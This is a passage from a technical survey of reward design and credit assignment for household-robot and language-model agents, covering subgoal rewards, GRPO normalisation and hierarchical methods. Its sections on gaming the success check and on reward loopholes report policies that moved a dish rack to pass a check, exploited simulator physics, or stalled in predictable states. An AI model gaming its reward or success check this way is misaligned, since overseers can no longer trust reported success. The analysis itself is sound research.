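| Pick up two bottles | 1,000 | 29.7% | 68.3% | 94% |

The estimates are rough, because some starting arrangements are easier than others and the policy acts more randomly in training than in tests. But they fit the results. Without demonstrations, no attempt succeeded, so every reward was zero and training changed nothing. At a 1.2% success rate, the policy had only a few successes to learn from.

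A high initial success rate doesn't guarantee a large gain. With 1,000 demonstrations, success at placing one object to the left of another rose only from 37.5%, the highest starting rate in the experiment, to 45.3%.

A measured success rate of zero does not always mean that training will fail. Yu and colleagues varied objects and physics far more in simulation than in their real tests, and their base policies succeeded in only 1.8% of simulated attempts on average. The rate was 0.0% on four of the eight tasks, yet after training it was between 21.7% and 99.7% on those four. There are probably two reasons for this. First, their simulator could run 4,096 environments at once on a single graphics processor. If one attempt in 5,000 succeeds, a batch of 4,096 has a 56% chance of containing a success, while a group of eight has almost no chance. Second, the base policies had learned roughly the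 right movements from demonstrations, so small random changes could turn a near miss into a success. By contrast, the model without demonstrations in the RoboTwin test showed no behaviour relevant to the task.

Learning therefore depends on how likely the agent is to reach success while exploring, which the base policy's success rate only roughly predicts. Yu and colleagues showed this with the cube. They trained one base policy on 70 good demonstrations plus 40 more good grasps, and another on the same 70 plus 40 demonstrations in which the hand missed or dropped the cube and tried again. The two policies performed equally well before reinforcement learning. Afterward, the first reached 40% success and the second 100%, because only the second had recovery movements for training to reinforce. Similarly, a policy trained to grasp bottles could learn to pinch a carrot, but one trained to grasp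 cups couldn't, since it had no pinching movement to build on.

For the kitchen task, this suggests that a few demonstrations with mistakes and recoveries may be more useful than their effect on the initial success rate implies. If the agent never turns on the microwave, it will never earn a reward, however much success-only training it gets on its other skills.

### A cube task where neither reward worked

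Sygkounas and colleagues also tested ordinary reinforcement learning, with a success-only reward and with a denser one. Both versions had a success rate of 0.00 on the cube task in the Robosuite simulator. The researchers did not test either version in the AI2-THOR kitchen.

The cube task is a Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The arm has to move a tower of four cubes from one container to another without putting a larger cube on a smaller one, which takes at least 15 pick-and-place moves. The learner trained for 50 million steps with *hindsight experience replay*, a technique that creates artificial successes from failed attempts. It recalculates the rewards as if an arrangement reached later in the attempt had been the goal. But if the arm rarely moves a cube, most of these artificial successes consist of leaving the cubes where they are.

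Discounting made the success-only version even harder. With the learner's discount factor of γ = 0.995, a reward 3,000 steps away counts for about 0.0000003 of its full value, and an attempt could last 12,000 steps.

The dense reward was the negative of the cubes' average distance from their goal positions, plus 5 for success and minus 1 whenever the cubes' heights were out of order. In the correct order, the largest cube is lowest and the smallest is highest, as in a finished tower. But solving the puzzle requires spreading the cubes over several containers, and a small cube resting on a container sits lower than the largest cube. Every resting arrangement between the first move and the last is therefore penalized. An agent that leaves the tower alone avoids the penalty and earns more reward than one that solves the puzzle at any realistic speed.

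The result is therefore weak evidence about success-only rewards and no evidence that partial rewards are better. It shows that an agent can fail at a hard task with either kind of reward, and that this dense reward encouraged the wrong behavior.

The kitchen figures in the same study belong to programs written by a language model:

| Method | Success, cubes | Success, kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, success-only reward | 0.00 | not run |
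| Reinforcement learning, dense reward | 0.00 | not run |
| Best of 24 programs, without further search | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Program search with a first-draft evaluator | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Program search with the refined evaluator | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Without further search, the best kitchen programs scored 0.22 on the evaluator's scale from 0 to 1, so they made some progress but never finished. The full search solved the task in the three kitchens it used and in 78% of attempts in kitchens it had not used. Scoring partial progress clearly helped here, but only after the evaluator was refined, since a first-draft evaluator led to no successes. We can learn little about rewards from the comparison with reinforcement learning, because the programs started with a language model's knowledge of how to solve such tasks.

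### Gaming the success check

An agent rewarded only for full success gets no reward for completing part of a task and stopping. It can still exploit flaws in the success check or in the simulator the check relies on.

Yu and colleagues found both problems in methods they compared with their own. In the dish-rack task, the check tested whether the plate was in the right position relative to a slot in the rack. A policy trained with the RialTo method learned to move the rack until the check passed, without putting the plate in it. The policy succeeded in 67.5% of simulated attempts and none of the real ones. A programmer could fix this fault in the check by also requiring the rack to stay put. Outside a simulator, the check is often a trained network that judges success from camera images, which adds its own mistakes.

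In the ball-pushing task, a policy trained with another method, FPO, learned to hit the table hard and trap the ball, which worked only under the simulator's contact physics. The ball did end up in the simulated goal, so a stricter check of its position would not have changed the result. The policy succeeded 91.1% of the time in simulation but 20.0% of the time on the real robot, where the movement was also unsafe.

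Yu and colleagues' own method scored only 50.4% on this task in simulation but 60.0% in reality. It used the same kind of success reward but kept the policy close to movements learned from real demonstrations, which left the policy less room to exploit the simulator.

The robot that pushed the can is a less clear case. Its designers hadn't planned for pushing, but they welcomed it, and the can ended up beside the pot. If the robot pushed a full glass of water instead, it might pass the same check but spill water on the table. Whether pushing counts as gaming the check depends on what the owner wanted besides the final position. A success check covers only the conditions someone thought to include.

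## How do subgoal rewards assign credit, and how much do they help?

A subgoal reward gives an agent credit for completing one step of a kitchen task, such as putting the bread away, even if the rest of the task fails. How much this helps depends partly on which actions receive the credit. Two systems that train language models to plan household tasks assign it very differently. One is EmboMatrix, a training environment from Lei and colleagues. The other, described in *ERA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), is a small vision-language model that learns first from demonstrations and then through reinforcement learning.

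### Two formulas and one attempt

EmboMatrix adds up three rewards at the end of an attempt, r_f + r_r + r_g. The first section set all the coefficients to 1 for illustration. The values that Lei and colleagues used are far from equal:

- r_f is 0.5 if the simulator can parse the plan and −1 if it can't
- r_r is 0.2 for each goal-relevant object the agent interacts with, up to a total of 1
- r_g is 30 times the share of goal predicates that hold at the end, so each kitchen predicate is worth 10

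ERA computes a reward at every turn t:

rₜ = rₜ(success) + rₜ(subgoal) + rₜ(behaviour)

In household planning, the success term is 4 when the whole goal holds, which also ends the attempt. The subgoal term is 1 the first time each goal condition holds. The behaviour term is −0.5 for any action the simulator can't carry out, such as picking something up with full hands. An agent keeps a subgoal reward even if it later undoes the work. EmboMatrix checks only the final state, so an agent that undid the work there would lose the reward.

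The planners also work differently. EmboMatrix's planner writes out a whole plan before any of it runs. ERA's planner sees a new camera image at each turn, writes some reasoning and picks one action. In both systems, a single action such as "find the apple" can cover a lot of walking, so the kitchen task takes about a dozen actions. Suppose the agent does this:

- Turns 1–4: find the apple, pick it up, find the microwave, open it
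- Turn 5: put the apple in the microwave
- Turns 6–8: find the bread, pick it up, find the fridge
- Turn 9: try to put the bread in the closed fridge, which fails
- Turn 10: open the fridge
- Turn 11: put the bread in the fridge
- Turn 12: declare the task done, with the microwave still off

For EmboMatrix, assume that the planner wrote the same actions in advance and that the simulator carried on past the failed one. Without discounting, the totals are:

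EmboMatrix: 0.5 + 4 × 0.2 + 2 × 10 = 21.3

ERA: 1 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.5

If the agent had also closed the microwave and switched it on, its total reward would have been 31.3 in EmboMatrix and 6.5 in ERA. The unfinished attempt therefore earns 68% of the full reward in EmboMatrix and 23% in ERA.

This difference can change which policy earns more. Policy X from the first section always puts both foods away but never turns on the microwave. Policy Y finishes the task 60% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing. If neither takes an invalid action, X averages 2 and Y averages 4.2 under ERA's rewards, while X averages 21.3 and Y about 19 under EmboMatrix's. To earn more than X, a policy like Y must finish the task in more than 29% of attempts under ERA's rewards and more than about 68% under EmboMatrix's.

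### When the credit arrives

EmboMatrix uses the GRPO formula from the previous section to turn a plan's total into an advantage, and every action in the plan gets that same advantage. Suppose the planner wrote three other plans for the same task. One put only the apple away (10.9), one picked up the apple and did nothing else useful (0.7), and one didn't parse (−1). The four totals have a mean of 7.98 and a standard deviation of 8.94, so our attempt gets an advantage of (21.3 − 7.98) / 8.94 = +1.49. Even the failed placement and the early stop get +1.49.

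ERA instead uses a value network, which works from the image, the instruction and a short history. Each turn gets a δ as in the previous section: its reward plus the change in the network's prediction. The advantage of the turn is then a weighted sum of its own δ and all later ones:

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Chen and colleagues set both γ and λ to 0.99, so each further turn reduces the weight by about 2%.

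Take the agent from the previous section that meets each predicate with probability 0.2, and ignore discounting in V. At the start, it can expect 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 from subgoals and 0.008 × 4 = 0.032 from success, so V is 0.632. With the apple in place, V is 2 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.56, and with both foods in place it is 0.2 + 0.2 × 4 = 1. The values of δ follow, here next to those for the same success reward without subgoal rewards:

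| Event | δ, success reward only | δ, with subgoal rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Apple in the microwave | +0.13 | +0.93 |
| Bread in the fridge | +0.64 | +1.44 |
| Microwave on, which completes the task | +3.20 | +4.00 |
| Attempt ends with the microwave off | −0.80 | −1.00 |

Each subgoal reward adds 0.8 to the δ of the turn that earned it, because the reward is 1 and the expected reward was 0.2. Among the subgoals, this matters most for the apple, which barely changes the output of a success-only value function. It matters even more before the first success, when every entry in the middle column would be zero.

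The rest of the attempt now looks like this, assuming that V changes only when a predicate does:

| Turn | Action | ERA's reward | ERA's advantage | EmboMatrix's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Fetch the apple, open the microwave | 0 | +0.81 to +0.86 | +1.49 |
| 5 | Put the apple in | +1 | +0.87 | +1.49 |
| 6–8 | Take the bread to the fridge | 0 | about −0.06 | +1.49 |
| 9 | Try the closed fridge | −0.5 | −0.06 | +1.49 |
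| 10 | Open the fridge | 0 | +0.45 | +1.49 |
| 11 | Put the bread in | +1 | +0.46 | +1.49 |
| 12 | Stop with the microwave off | 0 | −1.00 | +1.49 |

The biggest difference is at turn 12, where ERA discourages the mistake that made the agent fail the task and EmboMatrix reinforces it. But ERA also slightly discourages a correct action, because a reward counts toward the turns before it whether or not they helped. Taking the bread to the fridge gets the same slightly negative advantage as the failed placement because two mistakes came after it.

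These errors shrink with more attempts, because the agent will sometimes open the fridge first or remember the microwave from the same position. If the value network is accurate, the later δs average out to zero, leaving each turn with only its own δ. EmboMatrix also relies on averaging, but it has more error to average out because each plan contributes only one number.

*Replan for Error Recovery* (2026) combines the two approaches. A single score for the whole attempt, which includes partial credit, counts toward every turn's reward with a weight of 0.25. Rewards specific to each turn make up the rest.

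### Credit for turns instead of tokens

A language model writes its response in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many training methods estimate a value and an advantage for each token. ERA estimates one value per turn, before the model starts writing, and gives the resulting advantage to every token in the response.

Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches on tasks from two subsets they had kept out of training. Moving from token-level to turn-level estimates raised success from 48% to 60% on EB-ALFRED, a set of household planning tasks in AI2-THOR, and from 35.4% to 43.8% on EB-Manipulation, in which the model controls a simulated arm. A two-level scheme that also estimates token values did only slightly better than the token-level version.

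ERA attributes the gain to more stable learning, since a value estimate for half a sentence of reasoning means little. The number of tokens between an action and its reward may also matter. Responses in ERA's household demonstrations average about 160 tokens, so if a method applied a factor of 0.98 at every token instead of every turn, a reward one response later would keep only about 4% of its weight.

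More precise credit also helps without subgoal rewards, as in the student project on ALFWorld from the previous section. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds a correction for each step to GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt. As the correction's weight rose from 0 to 0.2, 0.5 and 1, ALFWorld success rose from 72.8% to 79.7%, 84.4% and 87.0%, averaged over three runs. So comparing a system with subgoal rewards to one without can mislead if they also assign credit differently.

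### What ERA's extra rewards added

ERA's reward experiment avoids that problem because Chen and colleagues changed only the rewards. The first row below shows the agent before reinforcement learning, when it had learned only from demonstrations and related data.

| Rewards in training | Household planning, unseen tasks | Arm control, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 47% | 32.3% |
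| Success only | 46% | 41.7% |
| Success and subgoals | 49% | 42.8% |
| Success and behaviour | 47% | 41.7% |
| All three | 60% | 43.8% |

On household planning, the full set of rewards beat success-only training by 14 points. Success-only training did not improve the agent, which started at 47% and ended at 46%. A lack of successes can't fully explain this, because the agent already completed 62% of the tasks in the training subsets before reinforcement learning, so it must have received plenty of success rewards. Training lasted only 15 rounds of 50 parallel attempts, however, and success-only training might have caught up with more time.

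Used alone, subgoal rewards added only 3 points and the penalty for invalid actions only 1. Chen and colleagues conclude that the two reinforce each other, which is plausible. If an agent is penalized for invalid actions but gets no subgoal rewards, then when it fails a task it is better off having done nothing than having tried actions that might be invalid. Subgoal rewards fix this, but without the penalty the agent has less reason to stop wasting its 30 turns on impossible actions.

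The results support this interpretation only weakly, though we can be fairly confident that the full set of rewards helped. Each success rate was measured on 100 unseen household tasks, so its standard error is about 5 points. If the errors are independent, the 14-point gain from the full set is about twice its standard error of 7. The claim that the rewards work better together rests on a difference of 60 − 49 − 47 + 46 = 10 points, which has a standard error of about 10. Testing all versions on the same tasks probably makes these comparisons somewhat more precise, but differences between training runs would make them less precise.

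On arm control, the pattern is reversed. Success-only training accounted for 9.4 points of the improvement, and the extra rewards added just 2.1, or about two tasks. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the short length of the attempts. Each lasts at most 15 turns, and the shortest tasks take four or five, so the final reward always comes soon.

The tasks differ in their rewards as well as their length. In household planning, a subgoal is part of the goal itself, such as a washed apple. In arm control, the agent gets the subgoal reward of 1 when the gripper first comes near an object named in the instruction, which is a much smaller achievement. The behaviour reward in arm control adds 0.5 for every turn in which more than three quarters of the model's description of the scene is correct, and subtracts 0.5 if less than a quarter is. The weak result may therefore be due as much to these rewards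 as to the tasks being short.

The description reward also goes against Chen and colleagues' advice to make the success reward larger than everything else an agent could accumulate. For the arm, success earns 3, but 15 accurate descriptions earn 7.5. An agent that finishes at turn 5 gets 5 × 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, so it could earn more by describing the table until time runs out. The success rate still rose during training, so the agent can't have learned to stall very often. A longer training run would give it more opportunity to learn to exploit this flaw.

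None of these rewards helped a model that started with no relevant skills. When Chen and colleagues skipped the demonstrations and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, it scored zero on every set of tasks, as it had before training. A subgoal reward is easier to earn than a success reward, but the agent must still complete a subgoal to earn it. EmboMatrix's planners learned without demonstrations, but they had a better start. The larger one, with seven billion parameters, scored 5.5% on the system's own benchmark before training and 65.8% after.

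### Credit for touching the right objects

EmboMatrix's 0.2 reward for interacting with a relevant object is meant for agents that can't yet meet any predicate. When Lei and colleagues trained a planner without this reward, the planner made little progress and levelled off at a low goal reward, while one trained with it improved quickly and ended much higher.

EmboMatrix presents its comparison with and without the touching reward as a test of learning from sparse rewards, but the planner without that reward still earned credit for each predicate. The experiment therefore doesn't compare partial credit with success-only reward. If anything, it suggests that predicate rewards can be too rare for a weak planner. The large overall gains from EmboMatrix don't show how much partial credit helps either, because they come from the whole system, including its generated tasks and the training itself.

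An example from Lei and colleagues, in which the task was to heat some chicken, shows why a planner might need a reward before it satisfies its first predicate. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote a plan that never opened the microwave, and it scored 0. DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model, got the chicken into the microwave but didn't turn it on, and scored 0.5. The trained planner did both and scored 1. Each failed plan left out one necessary action, but GPT-4o's omission came earlier and blocked everything after it, so predicate credit depends on where a plan goes wrong as well as on how much of it is right. The touching reward would give GPT-4o's plan some credit for picking up the chicken.

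But an agent can also collect this reward without trying to do the task. In the kitchen, it can earn a total of 0.8 by picking up and dropping each food and opening both doors. This is small compared with the reward of 10 for meeting a predicate, so an agent that can meet predicates has little reason to stop there. The kitchen evaluator of Sygkounas and colleagues gives relatively more credit for this kind of activity, since opening the microwave or the fridge earns at least 0.18 out of 1.

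Rules about which actions are acceptable carry a similar risk. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, tested one such rule on ALFWorld. It gave a step 0 if the step was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step with the same result, and 1 otherwise. They standardised these scores and added them to GRPO's advantage. After 60 rounds, success in familiar rooms was 11.4%, compared with 37.1% for GRPO alone. The agent had learned to avoid actions that scored 0 and instead to look around, check what it was carrying and examine objects, which all counted as having an effect.

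The same experiment worked much better, reaching 72.1% success, when a general-purpose model judged whether each step had made progress. Extra credit for individual steps therefore wasn't itself the problem. Each version was run only once at this stage, but the gap in success between the rule and the judge is very large.

ERA's penalty for invalid actions has the same loophole as the rule, because the agent could find the apple again and again without penalty. The agent has less reason to do this in ERA because a harmless action earns nothing. The advantage also includes later rewards, so an agent that wastes its turns loses the subgoal and success rewards it might have earned. In the test by Fan and colleagues, the extra credit for a step did not depend on what happened afterwards.

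### How group normalisation erases the size of partial credit

The small size of the touching reward looks like a safeguard, but GRPO can remove it. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at the kitchen task and only the last one meets a predicate. With equal shares, the scores are (0, 0, 0, 1/3). The mean is 0.083 and the standard deviation is 0.144, so the last attempt gets an advantage of

(0.333 − 0.083) / 0.144 = +1.73

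If the last attempt had completed the whole task, the scores would be (0, 0, 0, 1), with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433:

(1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73

The result is the same because multiplying every score by three also multiplies the standard deviation by three. Adding a constant to all the scores makes no difference either.

| Scores of four attempts | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1/3 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
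| 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 0, 0, 1/3, 1 | −0.82, −0.82, 0, +1.63 |
| 2/3, 1, 1, 1 | −1.73, +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 |

The size of partial credit matters again once a group contains both partial and full successes. In the third row, the attempt that met one predicate gets an advantage of zero. In the last row, the agent nearly always succeeds, and the attempt that missed one predicate gets −1.73, the same as if it had achieved nothing.

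In EmboMatrix, this means an attempt that only touches one relevant object can get an advantage of +1.73 if the other three attempts in its group touch none and no attempt meets a predicate. Reducing the coefficient from 0.2 to 0.02 wouldn't change that. ERA doesn't divide by a group's standard deviation, so its subgoal reward remains a quarter of the success reward.

Groups without any success are common early in training. In the first round of the ALFWorld runs by Fan and colleagues, every attempt failed in 9 of 16 groups. The amplification is useful when the partial credit is well chosen, because an attempt that puts the bread away is the best example the agent has. But badly chosen partial credit is amplified too, so a designer can't make it safe by reducing its size.

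In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents on ALFWorld with a reward of 10 for success and an extra reward, at most 0.1 per attempt, for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. With GRPO's usual normalisation, the success rate still collapsed to about zero in models of three sizes. The agents ended up in situations they could predict perfectly and stayed there until the step limit. When Wang varied the coefficient of the extra reward across a tenfold range, the advantages in failed groups stayed about the same size and every run collapsed.

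When Wang subtracted the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, success recovered to 51.6%, about the same as the 49.5% for ordinary training without the prediction reward. A run with this normalisation but no prediction reward reached 52.6%, so the reward didn't help with either normalisation. Predicting observations is a poor measure of progress. A reward for meeting goal predicates should be much less harmful, but the coefficient cancels in the same way for both.

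Without the division, the attempt that met one predicate gets +0.25 and the one that completed the task gets +0.75, which restores the proportions. But dropping the division doesn't always help. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained language models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Dropping the division left correctness similar, but the models failed to learn the format.

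Their own method normalises each reward separately and then adds the results. If each kitchen predicate counts as its own reward and only one attempt meets any predicates, that attempt gets +1.73 for meeting one and +5.20 for meeting all three, before a final rescaling across the whole batch. But applying this method to EmboMatrix's three rewards would put touching objects on the same scale as meeting predicates, even in groups where some attempts succeed, and the designer would have to add new weights to correct that. In Wang's experiments, a version of separate normalisation prevented the collapse but still did worse than training without the extra reward.

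Liu and colleagues also found that weights have limited effect when one reward is much easier to earn than another, because models tend to pursue the easy one anyway. Giving the easy reward only to attempts that also did well enough on the hard one worked better. For EmboMatrix, that would mean rewarding the agent for touching objects only after it has met a predicate. This would stop the agent from earning the touching reward without meeting a predicate, but it would also remove the reward from the early attempts it was meant to help.

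## How is credit divided between choosing a subgoal and carrying it out?

An agent can fail by choosing the wrong subgoal or by carrying out the right one badly. Suppose both foods are in place in the kitchen task and only the microwave switch remains. In one attempt, the agent decides to check on the bread. It walks to the fridge, opens it and looks inside without a wasted action, then runs out of steps. In another, it decides to turn on the microwave but leaves the door open and presses the switch repeatedly with no effect. Both attempts meet two of the three predicates, so they get the same success-only reward and the same q-score.

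The first agent opens doors correctly but should choose a different subgoal. The second should keep its subgoal and change its actions. GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage, so it can separate these two mistakes only by averaging over many attempts. Two-level methods try to separate them sooner.

### Options and MAXQ

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) describes extended courses of action as *options*. An option has three parts: a set of states in which it can start, a policy for choosing actions while it runs, and a rule for when it ends. The option "put the bread in the fridge" could start whenever the agent holds the bread in front of an open fridge, and end when the bread is inside or on the floor. An upper-level policy picks an option and, when that option ends, picks another.

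Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, split the value of such a choice in two. A programmer first divides the task into subtasks. If the agent is working on task i in state s and starts subtask a, then

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V(a, s) is the expected reward while carrying out subtask a from state s, and C(i, s, a) is the expected reward from the end of that subtask to the end of task i. In Dietterich's example, a taxi loses 1 point for every action and gains 20 for delivering a passenger. Fetching the passenger takes two actions, so V is −2. Delivering the passenger takes another eight, so C is 20 − 8 = 12, and the total, V + C, is 10.

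If each step also carried a small penalty, V for "put the apple away" would drop when the agent took a roundabout route, and C would drop when it finished in a position that made the rest of the task harder. But with a success-only reward and no step penalty, V is zero for every subtask except the one that completes the task, so the split gives no information about how well the agent handled the apple.

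### How HiPER assigns advantages

In HiPER, the method of Peng and colleagues, one language model chooses both the subgoals and the actions. At every turn it writes KEEP or SWITCH, then the old or new subgoal, then one action. Consecutive turns with the same subgoal form a *segment*. A value network predicts V_low(s, g), the expected return from state s while the agent pursues subgoal g, and V_high(s), the expected return from s when the agent is about to choose a new subgoal.

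For the actions, each turn gets a δ much like the one in earlier sections:

δₜ = rₜ + γV_next − V_low(sₜ, g)

V_next is V_low(sₜ₊₁, g) while the segment continues. On the last turn of a segment, V_next is V_high(sₜ₊₁), or zero if the attempt is over. The action's advantage is a weighted sum of δs, as in ERA, but the sum stops at the end of the segment.

A mistake in a later segment therefore doesn't count against actions in earlier segments. With ERA's rewards from the previous section, the turns that carry the bread to the fridge would get about +0.85 instead of −0.06, because the early stop falls in a later segment. The value for the failed placement in the closed fridge would also become positive, because it belongs to the same segment as the successful placement.

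For the subgoals, HiPER treats each segment as if it were a single long action. If segment k lasts n turns, starts in state s and ends in state s′, and earns a discounted reward of Rₖ, then

δₖ = Rₖ + γⁿV_high(s′) − V_high(s)

The subgoal's advantage adds the δs of later segments with decreasing weights, as before.

For the two failures from the start of this section, suppose that success earns a reward of 1 and there is no discounting. Suppose also that, with both foods in place, the agent chooses "turn on the microwave" a quarter of the time and then succeeds in 80% of attempts. The rest of the time, it checks on the bread and always runs out of steps. V_high is then 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. V_low is 0.8 for the microwave subgoal and 0 for the bread.

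| Last segment | Subgoal's advantage | First action's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on the bread, runs out of steps | −0.2 | 0 |
| Chooses the microwave, fails to switch it on | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Chooses the microwave, succeeds | +0.8 | +0.2 |

The actions get the right credit from the first attempt. Opening the fridge gets no blame, because the attempt could no longer succeed once the agent chose that subgoal, while the failure at the microwave counts heavily against the actions there. Telling the subgoals apart requires an average over several attempts, since both failures give −0.2. The microwave subgoal averages 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.2 = +0.6, and checking on the bread stays at −0.2.

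The decision to keep or switch has its own advantage:

A = (q − β) × (V_high(s) − V_low(s, g))

Here g is the old subgoal, q is 1 for SWITCH and 0 for KEEP, and β is the probability that the agent switches. Suppose the agent has just put the bread in the fridge. Its expected return is 0.05 if it keeps "put the bread away" as its subgoal and 0.2 if it chooses a new one, a difference of 0.15. If β is 0.4, switching gets 0.6 × 0.15 = +0.09 and keeping gets −0.4 × 0.15 = −0.06. These numbers come entirely from the value network's predictions. What happens later in the attempt affects them only by changing the network during training.

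### HiPER's results and the penalty for keeping a subgoal

Peng and colleagues tested HiPER on ALFWorld, with a reward of 10 for success. They compared it with GRPO, PPO and GiGPO. PPO uses an ordinary value network without subgoals. GiGPO compares attempts as GRPO does, but also compares different actions taken from the same state. Since HiPER's output format might help by itself, they also trained the other methods to write subgoals in the same format.

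| Method | Small model, usual format | Small model, subgoal format | Larger model, usual format |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 8.3% | 2.9% | 14.1% |
| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% | 82.8% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% | 85.4% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| HiPER | – | 95.3% | 97.4% |

The small model has 1.5 billion parameters and the larger one 7 billion. HiPER uses the subgoal format with both models. All figures are averages over three runs, though the GiGPO figures for the usual format come from the GiGPO paper.

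Writing subgoals accounts for about half of HiPER's 27-point lead over PPO with the small model, but it did not help GRPO. HiPER's remaining lead over GiGPO is 4.2 points, and some of that could be luck because the runs varied by a few points. HiPER also learned faster with the larger model, passing 80% success after about 50 training steps, while PPO and GRPO needed about 140.

HiPER's reward also complicates the comparison because it isn't quite success-only. It includes a penalty for every turn that the agent keeps its subgoal, which Peng and colleagues added to stop the agent from keeping one subgoal for the whole attempt. Without the penalty, the small model's success rate was 76.6%, no better than PPO's in the same format. It rose to 90.9% with a penalty of 0.1 and 95.3% with a penalty of 0.3.

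The penalty of 0.3 can also add up to more than the reward for success, since an agent that keeps its subgoal on 40 of ALFWorld's 50 turns loses 12. This gives the agent a reason to finish quickly, which the other methods' rewards didn't provide, so some of HiPER's gain may come from time pressure instead of better credit assignment. Giving PPO the same penalty per turn would test this. The agent could avoid the penalty by writing a new subgoal every turn, but Peng and colleagues report that this didn't happen. Switching became more frequent early in training and then levelled off.

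### Penalising bad subgoals and loops

HiPER leaves the value network to work out which subgoals are bad. Diao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HIPIF*, instead wrote rules that catch some of them directly. Success earns 10, and each of the following costs 0.1:

- a subgoal that names no object or place in the agent's surroundings
- in a successful attempt, a subgoal that ended with a failed action
- the same action with the same result for the third time under one subgoal
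- output in the wrong format

The first two rules concern the choice of subgoal and the third concerns its execution. In the kitchen, the agent would lose 0.1 for choosing the subgoal "tidy up", and 0.1 for trying a third time to put the bread into the closed fridge. It would lose nothing for deciding to check on the bread, because that subgoal names a real object and the agent can carry it out. The rules penalise malformed subgoals, but not well-formed ones that are useless. Diao and colleagues kept the rules narrow to leave less room for reward gaming. They also found that penalising the first repetition made training less stable than waiting for the second.

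HIPIF has no value network. Each step's score is the attempt's final reward plus the step's own penalties, and training normalises these scores within a group of attempts. As with the partial credit in the previous section, normalisation changes how much a penalty matters. If every attempt in a group fails and a tenth of the steps incur a penalty, the mean score is −0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.03, so a penalised step gets an advantage of −3 and every other step gets +0.33. If half of the steps belong to successful attempts, the standard deviation is about 5, and the same penalty lowers a step's advantage by only 0.02. The penalties therefore affect training mainly in groups where every attempt has the same outcome.

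Removing the penalties on subgoals and loops lowered the success rate on ALFWorld from 96.1% to 90.3% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 99.2% to 91.4% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

HIPIF also replaces each subgoal's history in the model's input with a short record when the subgoal ends. Before each decision, the model writes down whether the current subgoal is complete. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to put two rolls of toilet paper in the toilet. A version without the completion check put the first roll in place, then moved on to placing the second before it had found one. Both the subgoal and the action were reasonable, but the agent had switched subgoals too early.

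### Instructions that a flat reward cannot express

The methods so far divide credit for a single task reward between the two levels. Qian and colleagues argue that some instructions need a separate reward for each level. A *flat* reward r(s, a) depends only on the current state s and action a. Their upper-level reward r_H(o⁻, s, o) depends on the previous subtask o⁻, the state and the new subtask o. Their lower-level reward r_L(s, o, a) depends on the state, the current subtask and the action.

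The test used iTHOR, part of AI2-THOR, where an agent has to carry apples and eggs from a dining table to a sink. The agent is instructed never to deliver the same kind of food twice in a row and to stay away from a stool while fetching or delivering an egg.

Suppose there are two apples and two eggs, and one of each is already in the sink. The agent should fetch an apple next if it delivered the egg last, or an egg if it delivered the apple last. The kitchen looks the same in both cases, so a flat reward gives the same choice the same value and must be wrong in one of them. The stool instruction has a similar problem. An agent walking to the table with an empty gripper may be going to get an apple or an egg, and only its current subtask determines which.

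The proof applies to reward functions that lack access to the last delivery and the current subtask. If the state recorded this information, one reward function could express both instructions. An agent without two levels could also have this information.

Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o write both kinds of reward from the instructions, and also tried rewards written by experts. They trained a two-level agent in every case. The table shows how many of the policies followed each instruction perfectly. For GPT-4o's rewards, it counts only policies that completed the delivery task.

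| Reward in iTHOR | Alternated foods | Avoided the stool | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Flat, written by GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two-level, written by GPT-4o | 87.5% | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| Flat, written by experts | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Two-level, written by experts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The experts' flat reward kept the agent away from the stool on every trip, including trips for apples, which is stricter than the instruction. GPT-4o's flat rewards penalised closeness to the stool only when the agent picked up or placed something, so the agent still walked past it. GPT-4o wrote at most 24 candidates of each kind and some failed, so the percentages for its rewards are rough.

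The result was different in a salad-making game, where the instruction was to chop the vegetables in a certain order and the state already showed which ones the agent had chopped. When experts wrote the rewards, every policy followed the order, whether the reward was flat or two-level. When GPT-4o wrote them, 10% of the policies trained with flat rewards followed the order, compared with 93% of those trained with two-level rewards. A flat reward could express the instruction here, but it was much harder to write because the code had to work out from coordinates whether the agent was chopping an onion.

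The training procedure also simplifies credit assignment. Qian and colleagues train the lower level first and keep only versions that reliably complete their subtasks. They then train the upper level with the lower level fixed, so a failure at that stage is more likely to come from a bad choice of subtask. However, the lower level no longer adapts to what the upper level requires.

### The hand-off problem

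A subtask can earn its full reward and still leave the robot in a state where the next subtask can't start. Sutton and colleagues' definition allows for this by leaving out the second of two options if the first ends in a state where the second can't begin.

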